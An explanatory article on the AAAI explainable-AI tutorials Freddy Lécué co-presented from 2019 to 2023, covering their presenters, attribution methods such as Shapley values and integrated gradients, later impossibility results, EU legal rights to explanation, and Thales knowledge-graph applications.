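# Freddy Lécué's explainable AI tutorials, 2019–2023

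## The tutorials and their account of explainable AI

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that develops methods for explaining to people why an AI system made a decision or took an action. It drew wide attention in the late 2010s, when lenders, employers, hospitals and courts began to rely on machine-learning models that even specialists could not interpret. From 2019 to 2023, the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the main scientific meetings in AI, included a tutorial on XAI every year. Freddy Lécué was among the presenters each time. The 2020 tutorial, which had about 230 slides, is the best known.

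Lécué is a computer scientist who came to explainable AI from knowledge representation, the study of how to write down facts so that a program can reason with them. According to knowledgegraph.tech's *Freddy Lecue*, he worked at Orange Labs, the University of Manchester and IBM Research before joining Accenture Labs in 2016. According to AAAI (2023), he joined the technology company Thales in January 2019 and J.P. Morgan in August 2022. It also lists him as a research associate of the French institute INRIA.

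### Five editions, two teams

| Date and place | Title | Presenters |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January 2019, Honolulu | On Explainable AI: From Theory to Motivation, Applications and Limitations | Costabello, Giannotti, Guidotti, Hitzler, Lécué, Minervini, Sarker |
| 8 February 2020, New York | Explainable AI: Foundations, Industrial Applications, Practical Challenges, and Lessons Learned | Lécué, Gade, Giannotti, Geyik, Guidotti, Kenthapadi, Minervini, Mithal, Taly |
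| 3 February 2021, online | On Explainable AI: From Theory to Motivation, Industrial Applications and Coding Practices | Lécué, Giannotti, Guidotti, Minervini |
| 23 February 2022, online | On Explainable AI: From Theory to Motivation, Industrial Applications, XAI Coding & Engineering Practices | the same four |
| 7 February 2023, Washington | as in 2022 | the same four |

Like Lécué, Fosca Giannotti, Riccardo Guidotti and Pasquale Minervini appear on all five lists, which makes it hard to credit any one of them with a given slide. Giannotti and Guidotti were from a data-mining laboratory in Pisa, and Minervini was at University College London for most of the period.

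The tutorials included industrial applications from the start. AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2019) announced three: predicting flight delays, rating the risk of corporate contracts and spotting abnormal expense claims. The industrial content grew in 2020, when a second team joined the first. That team, Krishna Gade, Sahin Cem Geyik, Krishnaram Kenthapadi, Varun Mithal and Ankur Taly, had taught a tutorial in August 2019 at KDD, a large data mining conference. Gade had founded Fiddler Labs, a start-up that sells explanation software, and Taly worked there. The others came from LinkedIn, which Kenthapadi then left for Amazon. Their tutorial, *Explainable AI in Industry*, promised case studies from search, sales, lending and fraud detection.

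Lécué did not belong to this team. He is not named in its author list, on the page that Gade, Geyik and colleagues wrote for a later presentation of the same tutorial, or in the presenter list for the 2020 Web Conference (WWW). The KDD team knew his work, however. *Explainable AI in Industry* (2019), the conference's record of the session, lists among its references a paper on credit decisions that he wrote with Luca Costabello and others.

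The 2020 slides still show signs of the merger. AAAI's *Thirty-Fourth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists the session as three-quarters of a day with nine presenters. *Explainable AI in Industry* (Lecue, Gade and colleagues, 2020) kept the KDD title on its cover and lists eight names, without Giannotti. Several slides on knowledge graphs, which store facts as entities linked by named relations, carry the footer of another tutorial, dated 28 August 2019. Those slides cite a paper written by Lécué alone, so that part can safely be attributed to him. The LinkedIn and Fiddler cases, and probably most of the material on attribution methods, came from the other group.

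The second team did not return. AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2021) added programming practice, with code the audience could run in a browser through Google Colab. It also had a longer list of industrial cases, with eight named and "8 other use cases" unnamed. AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2022) extended the coding part to engineering, or how to adapt a method to a particular technical and business problem. AAAI's official programme lists the same four presenters for that year. By 2023 the plan also included 40 minutes on deep neural networks for images, text and time series.

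The evidence that the 2023 session took place is slightly weaker than for the others. AAAI's official programme gave it Room 201 of the Washington convention centre, from 2 to 6 p.m. On the tutorial's own page, AAAI's *On Explainable AI* (2023), the date and room are still marked "TBC" and the slides are still due. For 2022, by contrast, AAAI has a final slide deck with the session's date on it. The 2023 session very probably went ahead as scheduled, but a programme is published before the event and so isn't proof that it took place.

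The evidence of the tutorials' reach is their reuse in other teaching. *Explainable AI* (Giannotti and Pedreschi, 2019), taught at a Pisa summer school, uses the first tutorial's slides and credits them. *Explainable Machine Learning for Trustworthy AI*, a lecture from the same Pisa laboratory, opens with the tutorials' abstract almost word for word. Both come from the co-presenters' circle, so they are weak evidence that the tutorials had influence outside it.

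### Black boxes and two ways round them

Giannotti and Pedreschi define a black box as a model whose internals the observer either does not know, or knows but cannot interpret. A bank's loan model is a black box to applicants if the bank keeps it secret. If the model is a neural network, it can also be a black box to the bank's own engineer, who can print every number in it and still not find a reason for its decision. Publishing the network would let applicants see those numbers but would not help them interpret them.

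Lécué and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. One is to explain an existing model, which is called post-hoc explanation. The other is to build an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly. Their toy example is a decision tree that classifies people as fit or unfit. The first question is whether the person is under 30. For those under 30, the next question is whether they eat a lot of pizza, and for everyone else it is whether they exercise in the morning. The path through the questions is the complete reason for the classification. A falling rule list can also be read directly. It is an ordered list of if-then rules in which the estimated probability of the outcome drops with each rule, so the rules for the highest-risk cases come first.

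The tutorials also present logistic regression as interpretable. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Lécué evidently came to think the matter less simple, since ML Anthology lists a 2024 paper he co-wrote titled "Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?"

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as why a bank refused a particular applicant. It may point to input features, to training examples that influenced the model, or to a rule that holds for similar cases. A global explanation concerns the model's overall behaviour, such as what generally improves an applicant's chances. The global methods that Lécué and colleagues teach include the partial dependence plot, which shows how the average prediction changes as one or two features vary, and a permutation test, in which the analyst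 shuffles one feature's values across the data and measures how much the model's error rises.

One old global method shows how far it is possible to get without opening the model at all. Trepan, by Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik, dates from the mid-1990s and copies the behaviour of a neural network into a decision tree. Giannotti and Pedreschi go through it step by step:

1. Take the training examples that reach the current node of the tree. At the start this is the root, and all of them reach it.
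2. Generate further random examples that satisfy the conditions leading to that node, and have the network label them.
3. If every label agrees, stop there. Otherwise find the feature test that best separates the labels.
4. Expand that test into the form "at least *m* of these *n* conditions hold", add a branch for each outcome, and repeat until no node is left or the tree reaches a size limit.

The second step matters most because few training examples remain deep in a tree, while the network can label as many new ones as the algorithm generates. The tree is still a second model, though, and explains the network only where the two agree. The size limit that keeps the tree readable also restricts how closely it can follow the network. Every post-hoc method has some version of this problem.

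### "Not only Machine Learning!"

The abstract by Gade and colleagues covers only machine learning, but Lécué's group covered AI more broadly from 2019 onwards. They called the second part of the 2020 tutorial "Explanation in AI (not only Machine Learning!)" and kept the title in 2023. They argue that each branch of AI has something different to explain. In machine learning, an explanation identifies which features determined a classification; in planning, which actions are responsible for a plan; in constraint satisfaction, which constraints could be relaxed; and in knowledge representation, which axiom led to an inference.

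The examples that Giannotti and Pedreschi carried over from the 2019 tutorial illustrate the differences. When a user's demands for a timetable contradict each other, a useful explanation identifies the conflicting demands and suggests which to give up. Ulrich Junker published an algorithm for this, QuickXplain, in 2004. In 1995, Deborah McGuinness and Alexander Borgida worked on explaining why a logic-based system places one class of things under another. In robotics, Stephanie Rosenthal and colleagues had a robot narrate its journeys in 2016.

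Much of this work predates the deep-learning boom, and some of it has an advantage over machine learning. A symbolic AI system reasons with explicit facts and rules, so it can show the steps by which it reached a conclusion. A neural network can show only arithmetic, but it can learn from photographs and free text for which nobody has managed to write the rules. The presenters therefore aimed to combine "the best of symbolic AI and traditional Machine Learning", a goal they stated in AAAI's 2019 abstract and repeated through 2023. Lécué wanted to do this with knowledge graphs, and argued for them in an article of his own in the journal *Semantic Web* in 2020.

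The map supports the claim that "explanation" has many meanings in AI, but it gives much less support to the hope of combining them. A procedure that finds clashing constraints needs constraints that somebody has already stated, and an image classifier has none. The presenters said openly in the AAAI outline that they would cover most definitions but "only go deep" in two areas, explainable machine learning and machine learning with knowledge graphs, while the other fields got an overview.

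If the fields disagree on what an explanation is, they need some common way to tell a good one from a bad one. The tutorial's answer was a set of six measures from a 2018 Accenture paper, *Understanding Machines*, by Lécué and his colleague Dadong Wan. Han and Lucini, in *Memorandum Regarding NIST’s Draft Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, restated them when Accenture commented on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency:

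- **Comprehensibility:** how much effort a person needs to interpret the explanation.
- **Succinctness:** how concise it is.
- **Actionability:** what one can do with it.
- **Reusability:** whether another AI system could interpret or reuse it.
- **Accuracy:** how accurate the explanation is.
- **Completeness:** whether it explains the decision fully or only in part.

These are sensible questions, but none comes with a unit or a procedure, so two people could score the same explanation differently and both be right. The meanings of the terms also vary. For Lecue and colleagues, reusability means whether one can personalise the explanation, which is different from reuse by a machine. Han and Lucini warn that the measures conflict, so an explanation might be complete, actionable and reusable but not succinct. They also concede in the same memorandum that researchers have no agreed benchmarks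 for accuracy.

The presenters knew that measuring interpretability was a weak point. Giannotti and Pedreschi call it a latent property, which nobody can measure directly, and propose to measure its effects on people by testing whether users can predict what the model will do and notice when it makes a mistake. Lecue and colleagues complain that evaluation too often relies on size instead, such as the number of non-zero weights in a linear model or of conditions in a rule. They prefer social-science criteria, taken from Tim Miller's survey of how people explain things to each other: truth, usefulness, relevance, generality and coherence with what the listener already believes. Coherence can conflict with truth, because an accurate explanation of a model that has learned something wrong or surprising will clash with the listener's beliefs, while an explanation that fits those beliefs may mislead.

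### Business, debugging and the law

Lécué and colleagues give three kinds of reason for explaining AI models. The business case starts from the needs of the people around a model. Customer support has to answer complaints, operations staff have to monitor the system, auditors want to know whether its decisions are fair, and the people affected by those decisions want to know how to get better ones. The list is plausible, and these different needs explain why a single explanation will rarely serve everybody. But the slides include no measurements of what unexplained models cost a company, and some of the presenters had a commercial interest in explainable AI. On the last page, they invite the audience to write in for a trial of Fiddler's product or the Thales platform.

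Debugging is the more modest motive and the easier one to check. The deck includes a photograph that a network has labelled "clog", with the question of why. An engineer who can see which part of the picture led to the label knows where to start looking, and can test whether that part is responsible by changing the picture or the model. An explanation can be useful for this purpose even if no customer sees it.

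The slides state the legal motive for explainable AI most firmly, but not all of their evidence is sound. They are right about credit in the United States, where the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that turns down an applicant to be ready to give the specific principal reasons. Their list of "growing global AI regulation" is less reliable because it mixes laws with bills. It includes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), California's privacy law, three state bills and the Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019. The slide says the last of these "requires" companies to assess their automated systems, but Congress did not pass it.

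Lecue and colleagues write that Article 22 of the GDPR "empowers individuals with the right to demand an explanation" of an automated decision that affects them, but the article does not mention explanations. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows exceptions, it requires safeguards, including human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the Regulation's preamble, says these safeguards should include the right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" (quoted in Wavestone, 2019). Recitals help courts interpret EU law but do not create rights by themselves.

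Lawyers and computer scientists had been arguing over this gap for years before the 2020 tutorial. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that no such right exists. They read the law as entitling people to a general description of how a system works, but not to an explanation of a particular decision. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed. They pointed to Articles 13 to 15, which entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and argued that information is meaningful only if it is enough to help someone exercise their rights. Giannotti and Pedreschi listed the first two papers in their references, but told their students that the GDPR establishes a right to "meaningful *explanations* of the logic involved", replacing the regulation's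 word "information" with the conclusion under dispute.

The Court of Justice of the European Union settled much of the question on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile-phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. It based this right on Article 15 of the GDPR, the right of access, and used Article 22 to define which decisions it covers. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome, which is close to what the tutorials call a counterfactual explanation. If a company claims trade secrets,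 an authority or court must weigh them against the person's right.

The presenters were roughly right about how the law would be settled, but they named the wrong article, and in 2020 they presented as settled a question that stayed open for another five years. The right is also narrower than the slide implies, because Article 22 doesn't cover decisions in which a human plays a real part.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers some of those cases. Its Article 86 lets a person ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as credit scoring and recruitment. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but the decision need not be fully automated.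 Under the Act's timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, to December 2027 at the latest for the uses on that list. This could affect Article 86 indirectly, because those rules determine which systems count as high-risk.

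## The attribution methods they taught and what the theory proves

The machine-learning part of the 2020 tutorial concentrates on feature attribution, which divides the credit for one prediction among the input features. The features are pixels in a photograph, words in a review, and facts such as income in a loan application. Lécué and colleagues call this a "reductive" but "surprisingly useful" way of asking why a model made a prediction. It is reductive because the answer is only a list of numbers, with no account of how the model combined the features. The presenters suggest using the numbers to debug a model, look for weaknesses an attacker could exploit, extract rules, and explain a decision to a customer. The last use is the most demanding, because a customer may act on the numbers without being able to check them.

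### Removing features and following gradients

The simplest method is ablation, which means dropping a feature and crediting it with the change in the prediction. Suppose a credit model scores an applicant at 0.2 when it has no information about them, 0.5 with their income alone, 0.3 with their repayment history alone, and 0.8 with both. Dropping income from the full application lowers the score by 0.5, and dropping repayment history lowers it by 0.3. These credits add up to 0.8, although the two features together raised the score by only 0.6, because the features reinforce each other and ablation counts their joint effect twice. Lécué and colleagues add that deleting features produces unrealistic inputs and can take a lot of computing.

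Neural networks allow a method that needs less computation. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives an attribution called feature times gradient. This is exact for a linear model, where it equals weight times value, but it can be badly wrong for other models. For example, the function F(x, y) = xy has an output of 6 at the point (2, 3). The gradient for x is 3, so x's attribution is 2 × 3 = 6. The gradient for y is 2, so y's attribution is also 6, and the two attributions add up to twice the output.

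The method can also give a feature too little credit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a tiny network whose output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input rises from 0 to 1, and then stays flat, which is called saturation. When the input is 2, the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit for an output that it alone produced. The tutorial's example is a photograph that a network labels "fireboat". Once the network is confident, small changes to the picture hardly change the score, and the gradients look like noise.

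Methods such as DeepLift and layer-wise relevance propagation are designed to avoid saturation by passing the score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. However, the credit they give each input can depend on how a programmer wrote the network. For example, x × y × z and x × (y × z) always have the same value, but these methods may divide the credit among x, y and z differently.

### Shapley values

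Lloyd Shapley published a rule in 1953 for dividing the gain from a joint venture. Let N be the set of n players, and v(S) the gain that a group S would make on its own. The Shapley value of player i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before player i if the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all possible orders of arrival.

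In the credit example, the players are the two features, which can be added in two orders. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 0.4. Repayment history adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so its share is 0.2. The shares add up to the gain of 0.6.

The 2020 slides print the fraction upside down. In this example, that would change a weight of 1/2 to 2 and give shares of 1.6 and 0.8. The verbal explanation on the same slide is correct, so this looks like a typo, but anyone who programmed the formula from the slide would get wrong results.

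The slides justify the rule by four axioms, which only the Shapley value satisfies:

- Dummy: a player who never contributes gets nothing.
- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total gain.
- Symmetry: players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- Linearity: if one game is a weighted sum of two others, so are its shares.

The rule is hard to apply to a model because the formula needs an output for every subset of the features, and most models can't run with features missing. Usually, the absent features are filled in with values drawn from some distribution and the outputs are averaged. In *The Explanation Game*, written at Fiddler Labs, Merrick and Taly (2019) showed how much the attributions depend on that distribution. They imagine a removal company whose applicants have two features, being male and being good at lifting. Half the applicants are men who lift well, 40% are men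 who don't, and 10% are women who don't. One model ignores lifting and hires every man, while another hires only men who lift well. The table gives the attributions for a man who lifts well.

| Source of the values for absent features | Model that hires all men: male / lifting | Model that hires men who lift well: male / lifting |
|---|---|---|
| People who match on the known features (SHAP as first defined) | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.028 / 0.472 |
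| All applicants (KernelSHAP) | 0.10 / 0 | 0.05 / 0.45 |
| All applicants, one feature at a time (QII) | 0.10 / 0 | 0.075 / 0.475 |
| Every possible value, with equal weight (IME) | 0.50 / 0 | 0.375 / 0.375 |

SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, gives lifting as much credit as sex in a model that doesn't use lifting. Every good lifter among the applicants is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well is enough to predict that the model will hire him. An auditor who relied on these numbers would think the model weighed strength and sex equally, when it rejects all women. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the game, not the model, and lifting does contribute to the game.

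Drawing from all applicants removes the false credit. The most widely used SHAP software works this way, according to *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025). But for the second model, which needs both features equally, this method gives them very unequal shares, because being male is common among the applicants and lifting well is less common. Only the uniform distribution gives the intuitive answer for both models. However, it gives full weight to improbable inputs, which can hide what the model does with realistic ones.

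Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since the number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature. Sampling some of the orders in which features can be added helps, but Lécué and colleagues consider the method infeasible for models with hundreds of features, such as image classifiers.

### Integrated gradients and the baseline

Integrated gradients is practical for images. The user chooses a baseline, such as a black picture or an empty text, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the real input x:

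$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps along the line usually bring the sum within 5% of the exact value. The method handles saturation because it includes the part of the line where the output is still rising. In the network whose output levels off at 1, the gradient is 1 as the input goes from 0 to 1 and zero from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the feature the full credit of 1. In general, the features' shares add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness.

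Completeness constrains only the sum of the attributions, so their split can change with the baseline even when the model and input stay the same. For the function xy, y averages 1.5 along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to the point (2, 3), so x gets 2 × 1.5 = 3, while x averages 1, so y gets 3 × 1 = 3. From the baseline (1, 0), x moves by only 1 and gets 1 × 1.5 = 1.5, while y gets 3 × 1.5 = 4.5. The total is 6 both times because the function is zero at both baselines, but y's share rises from half to three quarters.

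Lécué and colleagues accept this and treat the baseline as part of the question. They borrow an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, in which a man has indigestion, his doctor blames an ulcer and his wife blames the turnips he ate. Both are right relative to their own baselines. This is a good defence of the method, but it means that an attribution reported without its baseline is incomplete. Users must also find a sensible baseline, which is sometimes hard. LinkedIn's engineers found no neutral job candidate and chose a new baseline for each search. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* that even the black picture has a flaw, because black pixels don't differ from the baseline and so get no credit, even in a photograph of a blackbird.

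### Two bugs and some admitted limits

The tutorial's best evidence for attribution methods is that they helped find two faults. One was in a network that predicted whether molecules would bind to a biological target. Integrated gradients gave several atoms identical attributions although they had different neighbours. According to the slides, a bug had stopped the network's processed bond features from affecting the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues, who found the fault, describe it more narrowly. They say the network had not fully combined the features of atoms and atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond contributed identically. They confirmed this by examining the architecture.

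The other network predicted diseases from chest X-rays, and the attributions highlighted radiologists' marks on the images instead of the disease. This is plausible, but the slides don't name the network or report the obvious check of erasing the marks to see whether the predictions change.

Lécué and colleagues acknowledge that attributions ignore interactions between features or average them out, don't show which training examples influenced a prediction, and describe one prediction rather than the model's global behaviour. The presenters also describe a model for which attributions are useless. It outputs TRUE when a picture has an even number of black pixels. Changing any pixel between black and white reverses the answer, so every pixel matters equally, and attribution scores can't express that the answer depends on whether the number of black pixels is even.

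The tutorial covers some alternatives more briefly. LIME fits a linear model to the black box's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it. Prototype methods show examples chosen to represent the training data, alongside "criticisms", which are examples that the prototypes represent badly.

### Do the axioms single out a method?

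Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an experiment that would separate a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the data. One common test deletes the pixels with the highest attributions and checks that the score falls, but the score may fall only because the network has never seen pictures with pixels missing. They therefore listed properties that any attribution method should have and argued that these lead to integrated gradients. The 2020 slides repeat this conclusion, calling integrated gradients "the unique path-integral method" that satisfies six axioms. Taly, one of the presenters, had co-invented the method.

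The argument has two steps, and later authors found errors in both. The first is the claim that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from baseline to input, satisfy four of the axioms. Sundararajan and colleagues took this from Eric Friedman's theorem about sharing costs, but Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem doesn't carry over to neural networks. It assumes that costs never fall when somebody demands more and that nobody's share is negative, whereas a network's output can fall as a feature rises. Without those assumptions the claim is false, because methods that use routes that double back on themselves, which Friedman's theorem doesn't cover, also satisfy the axioms.

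The slide's wording depends on the second step, which claims that the straight line is the only route that treats symmetric features equally. Lundstrom and colleagues credit Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas with showing in 2021 that other single routes also satisfy all the axioms, though none is as simple.

Both steps can be repaired. Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which says that no feature may receive a negative share if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. With this axiom, the permitted methods are exactly the averages over routes that never double back. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then proved that integrated gradients is unique under several sets of axioms. One set requires the shares to stay the same when a feature's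 units change, say from dollars to euros. Integrated gradients now has sound uniqueness theorems, but they aren't the one the tutorial taught.

The Shapley value's uniqueness theorem has held up better. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) sets out the properties that, in machine learning, only the Shapley value satisfies. But the theorem applies only after someone has decided what the model outputs when features are absent, and different decisions about this produced the four different rows in Merrick and Taly's example.

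Integrated gradients and the Shapley value each have a uniqueness theorem, but these theorems can't settle which method to use. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first number, since it is the smaller one along the line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each number half, since neither can raise the output alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

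Some defenders now build on that concession. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats axioms as modelling choices and calls the question of which of two explanations is correct "usually ill-posed". This position is reasonable but weaker than the slides', which present the axioms as a justification. Users can learn from the axioms what kind of division they have chosen, but not whether it answers their question.

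### What users can infer from an attribution

A rejected applicant typically wants to know what would happen if something changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions can be worthless for this purpose. The theorem covers every method that is complete and treats features separately when the model does, including SHAP and integrated gradients. For any such method, a reasonably flexible class of models contains a model for every combination of attribution and behaviour near the applicant.

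Suppose a model scores credit using only the number of credit cards a person has, giving 0.2 for none, 0.9 for three and 0.7 for six. Measured from a baseline of no cards, an applicant with six gets an attribution of +0.5 for cards, even though a seventh would probably lower the score. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the whole change in score from the baseline, so it can fail to show how the score changes near the applicant's current number of cards.

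The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions might still work well on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They checked whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images. In the X-ray case, the sensitivity results mean that a high attribution on a radiologist's mark is weak evidence that the mark affects the prediction.

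The tutorial had rejected plain gradients because they fail under saturation. The two findings are compatible, since a gradient describes the effect of a small change, while integrated gradients accounts for the difference from a baseline. Merrick and Taly had already argued that attributions should be read as comparisons with a baseline. On that reading, the theorem invalidates a common use of attributions but not their definition. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing this directly by changing the feature and running the model again. This is reliable but can be slow. In their example, checking ten pixels for a watermark takes about 20,000 runs.

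In 2025, Günther and colleagues asked whether an explanation adds any information beyond the prediction itself. They start with all the models that could have made the prediction and keep only those that would also have produced the same explanation. They call the explanation "informative" if the remaining set is less complex, which they measure by how well its members can fit random labels. SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth, because such trees can have leaves so small that they fit any sample of data without affecting the averages from which SHAP computes its shares. SHAP passes if the depth is limited. Gradients and counterfactual explanations also fail for very flexible models and pass for suitably restricted ones.

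From this they conclude that local explanations of complex black boxes provide no tangible information, and they doubt that current methods can satisfy Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. This conclusion is stronger than the theorem about trees supports, because the theorem's guarantee holds for any fixed limit on depth, and every real tree has one. But the proof for trees of depth K uses at least 2^K data points, which is over a billion at depth 30, so the guarantee may mean little for deep trees. They leave open whether the result extends to integrated gradients, which they think might behave differently from plain gradients because it covers more of the input space. They propose that developers disclose either how simple the model is or the region in which an explanation stays stable.

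Another line of criticism compares SHAP scores with a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which SHAP scores mislead about relevance. Some involve continuous models, which answers the objection that the problem affects only artificial models with discrete outputs. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (2025), which is from the same school and unrelated to Merrick and Taly's paper, defends Shapley's rule but redefines the game to which it applies.

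Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads proved the newest result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026). When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them by overall importance can be faithful to each model, stable when the developer retrains it, and complete, with every feature ranked. They checked the proof by computer in Lean. Retraining can produce two equally good models that rely on correlated features in opposite orders. A stable ranking must be the same for both, so it is either wrong about one of them or leaves the features tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed this instability. A lender might therefore name income as the main reason for a refusal, retrain the same model on the same data, and then name the debt-to-income ratio.

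Caraker and colleagues say this is "not a criticism of SHAP", which computes the correct Shapley values for each model. They propose averaging the attributions over at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties where the order is still unsettled. They found that this reduces reversals to below 1%. The average better shows what such models generally rely on, but the decision to refuse the applicant came from just one of them, and that model may well have relied much more on one of the tied features than on the other.

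## The industrial cases and what they show

Lécué's objection to feature attribution is simpler than the theorists'. Even a correct attribution for a photograph only highlights pixels, and a person still has to work out what they show and why they matter. In his 2020 *Semantic Web* article, *On The Role of Knowledge Graphs in Explainable AI*, Lécué argues that such highlights "do not capture any semantics" and that feature importance goes no further than correlation. He proposes to supply the missing meaning from a knowledge graph. To a network, "boulder" is one output among many, but a graph can record that a boulder is a rock, that landslides bring rocks down, and that a rock on a railway line obstructs trains.

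### The boulder on the line

Lécué and colleagues illustrated the idea in 2020 with a train whose camera has picked up something on the track. The software gets from the picture to an explanation in three steps:

1. A detector, which is a neural network that finds objects in an image and scores its confidence in each, returns boulder (0.81), railway (0.90) and tunnel (0.74).
2. The software looks up these labels in a knowledge graph and finds the relations that connect them, such as "boulder – obstructing – train".
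3. It combines the labels and relations into a statement that a boulder from a landslide is obstructing a particular train, which it names.

Much of this statement can't be seen in the picture. The train's name must come from operating data. The landslide is an inference, since the boulder could also have fallen off a wagon. Lécué writes that knowledge graphs support causation "natively", but even if a graph holds the general fact that landslides put boulders on railway lines, somebody still has to check that it happened this time.

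For a driver, the statement is still more useful than a heat map, because it explains the scene and suggests what to do. But it doesn't explain why the network assigned the label "boulder". If the network mislabels a tarpaulin as a boulder, the software will produce an equally fluent sentence about a boulder and a landslide, and the driver will have no more reason to doubt it. Another case in the slides comes closer to addressing this problem. A train recommends going on or returning to the station, and a person has to approve the recommendation. The explanation is based on epistemic uncertainty, which is the uncertainty that comes from training the network on too few similar examples.

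The journal's reviewers, whose reports are public, were also troubled by the role of the graph. In the first round, one recommended rejecting Lécué's article because that role was "not convincingly established or explained". Another, Guilin Qi, asked for major changes and complained that the passage on computer vision raised questions without indicating how a graph could help answer them. Lécué rewrote the article, and all three reviewers of the revised version were willing to see it published, one of them after proofreading.

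Thales later used the graph earlier in the process, to adjust the detector's scores. It filed a provisional patent application on 24 February 2020, sixteen days after the tutorial. Thales Canada's patent, *Enhanced image object detection using semantic knowledge graph augmentation*, followed in September 2024 and names Lécué, Beach and Pommellet (2024) as inventors. The software takes each label above a minimum score and looks up related labels in DBpedia, a graph extracted from Wikipedia. It adds up the scores of the related labels that the detector has also found in the picture, and raises the original label's score if the total is high enough. In the patent's example, "man" goes from 46% to 56% and "paddle" from 50% to 74%, and a boat and a lifejacket that the detector had not initially reported also appear.

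This explains part of the label. The software added ten points to "man" because it had also found a person and a boat, and an engineer could confirm that by deleting the links and running it again. The other 46 points came from the network, and Thales Canada concedes that the network's reasoning "generally cannot be explained to a person". The method also favours objects that usually occur together. Thales lists obstacle detection in front of trains among its uses, but the most dangerous obstacles may be things that don't belong on a railway. The graph probably wouldn't raise the score of a sofa on the track, and one version of the method can lower the scores of objects that lack support.

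Lécué described the aim in similar terms in a 2021 talk. His example was a network that recognises a naval mine by its similarity to earlier observations but gives no reason that a person could follow. In *On The Role Of Knowledge Graphs In Explainable Machine Learning*, Lécué offered a system that would produce a "human-like explanation" for any class of object in a graph of 4,233,000 entries. "Human-like" also accurately describes the explanation in the train example, which a person might give for the same label, however the network reached it.

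### Looking inside the network

Researchers have to connect the graph to a network's workings to find out why the network chose a label. Guan, Lécué and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Knowledge-Aware Neuron Interpretation for Scene Classification* with networks that classify photographs of places. In one example, a network labels a bedroom a "utility room".

They first find out which objects each neuron responds to, using photographs in which people have already outlined the objects. They compare the area where a neuron is active with the area of each object, and the score is the overlap divided by the total area the two cover. The score can be quite low; the "water detector" they use to illustrate the technique scores 0.14. They then use ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge, to list the objects that belong to each kind of scene, such as a bed, a nightstand and a lamp for a bedroom.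 If the neurons responded to the armchair, floor and walls but not to the bed, that would help explain the wrong label.

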